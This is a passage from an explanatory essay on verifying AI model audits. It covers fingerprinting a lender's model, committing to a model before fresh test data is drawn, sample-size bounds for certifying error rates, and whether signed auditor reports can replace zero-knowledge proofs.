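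Fingerprints need less cooperation. During the audit, the auditor could send 300 made-up applicants through the lender's model and keep the decisions as a fingerprint, then send the same applicants through every month and compare. If a new model decided 1% of such applicants differently, the auditor would probably notice. A change that affected only a rare kind of applicant could easily go unnoticed, and a difference wouldn't show whether the new model was better or worse. The lender should also count these decisions towards its limit on questions about the model.

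A chatbot is harder to fingerprint because it chooses its words partly at random, so the same model can give two different answers to the same question. Song says clients can't detect occasional substitutions from the text alone. More precise methods compare a model's internal numbers or run it again with the same random choices. They require the weights, the full text including any hidden prompt, and the random seed. A customer of a closed model has none of these. An auditor working inside the developer could have all three and rerun a sample of real answers.

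### Fresh data after the commitment

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that some assumptions behind cryptographic certificates of models do not hold in practice. They propose a strict order for the audit: the developer commits to the model, the auditor draws fresh test data at random, and then the developer proves the result. The test data must be independent of both the model and its training data. This rules out well-known public datasets, and test sets that the developer has largely seen in an earlier audit.

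With an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, the developer sees the test data, so the auditor has to replace it every time, which can be expensive. In contrast, AVERI could hope to reuse its prompts after the Gemini trial.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how much data an auditor needs. Suppose the auditor wants to certify that a model's error rate is at most *t*. The auditor tests *n* cases and passes the model if the observed error rate is no more than *t* + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. The probability of failing a model that meets the standard, or of passing one whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ, is in each case at most

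2e^(−2*n*δ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, this probability is below 0.001. To certify an error rate of 5%, the auditor would pass a model with up to 7% errors in the test, and could be confident that its true error rate was at most 9%. A margin of one point would take 40,000 cases, and with only 1,000 cases the margin would have to be about six points. Luck and colleagues give a similar method for differences in approval rates between groups, so the lender's regulator should first ask how many applicants the auditor tested, and then ask about the cryptography.

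### Do partners who trust each other need a proof?

The lender and the auditor don't need a proof to convince each other, but one may be worth making to convince people outside the audit.

The obvious alternative is for the auditor to digitally sign a short report containing the commitments to the model and the records, the two totals and the date. Anyone can confirm that the report came from the auditor and that nobody has altered it. Signing takes almost no extra work and is possible for a model of any size. The report can also include judgements that no proof could express, such as whether the lender has a good reason to rely so heavily on income. Regulators and courts know how to deal with expert reports, but they would probably need an expert to explain a zero-knowledge proof.

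Policharla objects that auditors have typically been for-profit organisations, paid by the companies they examine. This is a good reason to want a proof when a commercial auditor has one large client, but a weaker reason when the auditor takes no payment. A long partnership between developer and auditor can strengthen the objection, since outsiders may be suspicious of the friendship that makes an audit easy to arrange.

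With a proof, outsiders would not need to trust anyone's arithmetic, but the arithmetic is rarely the most doubtful part of an audit. A proof can't show that the 1,000 applicants were a fair sample, that the auditor assigned them to the right groups, or that approval rates were the right thing to compare. South and colleagues accept that a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Outsiders also have to trust the software that checks the proof. Solberg notes that Anthropic had a computer verify the mathematics behind FlashProve but only tested the programs that carry it out.

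For most audits between willing partners, a signed statement from a respected auditor is enough if it includes the commitments. The commitments take seconds to make, and they let the lender produce a proof later if somebody disputes the result. But the lender can do this only while it still has the model, the records and the random numbers behind the commitments. Data protection law may require it to delete the records long before a dispute reaches court. A lender with a small model and a controversial result should therefore make the proof on the day of the audit, because people can still check it after the records are gone.
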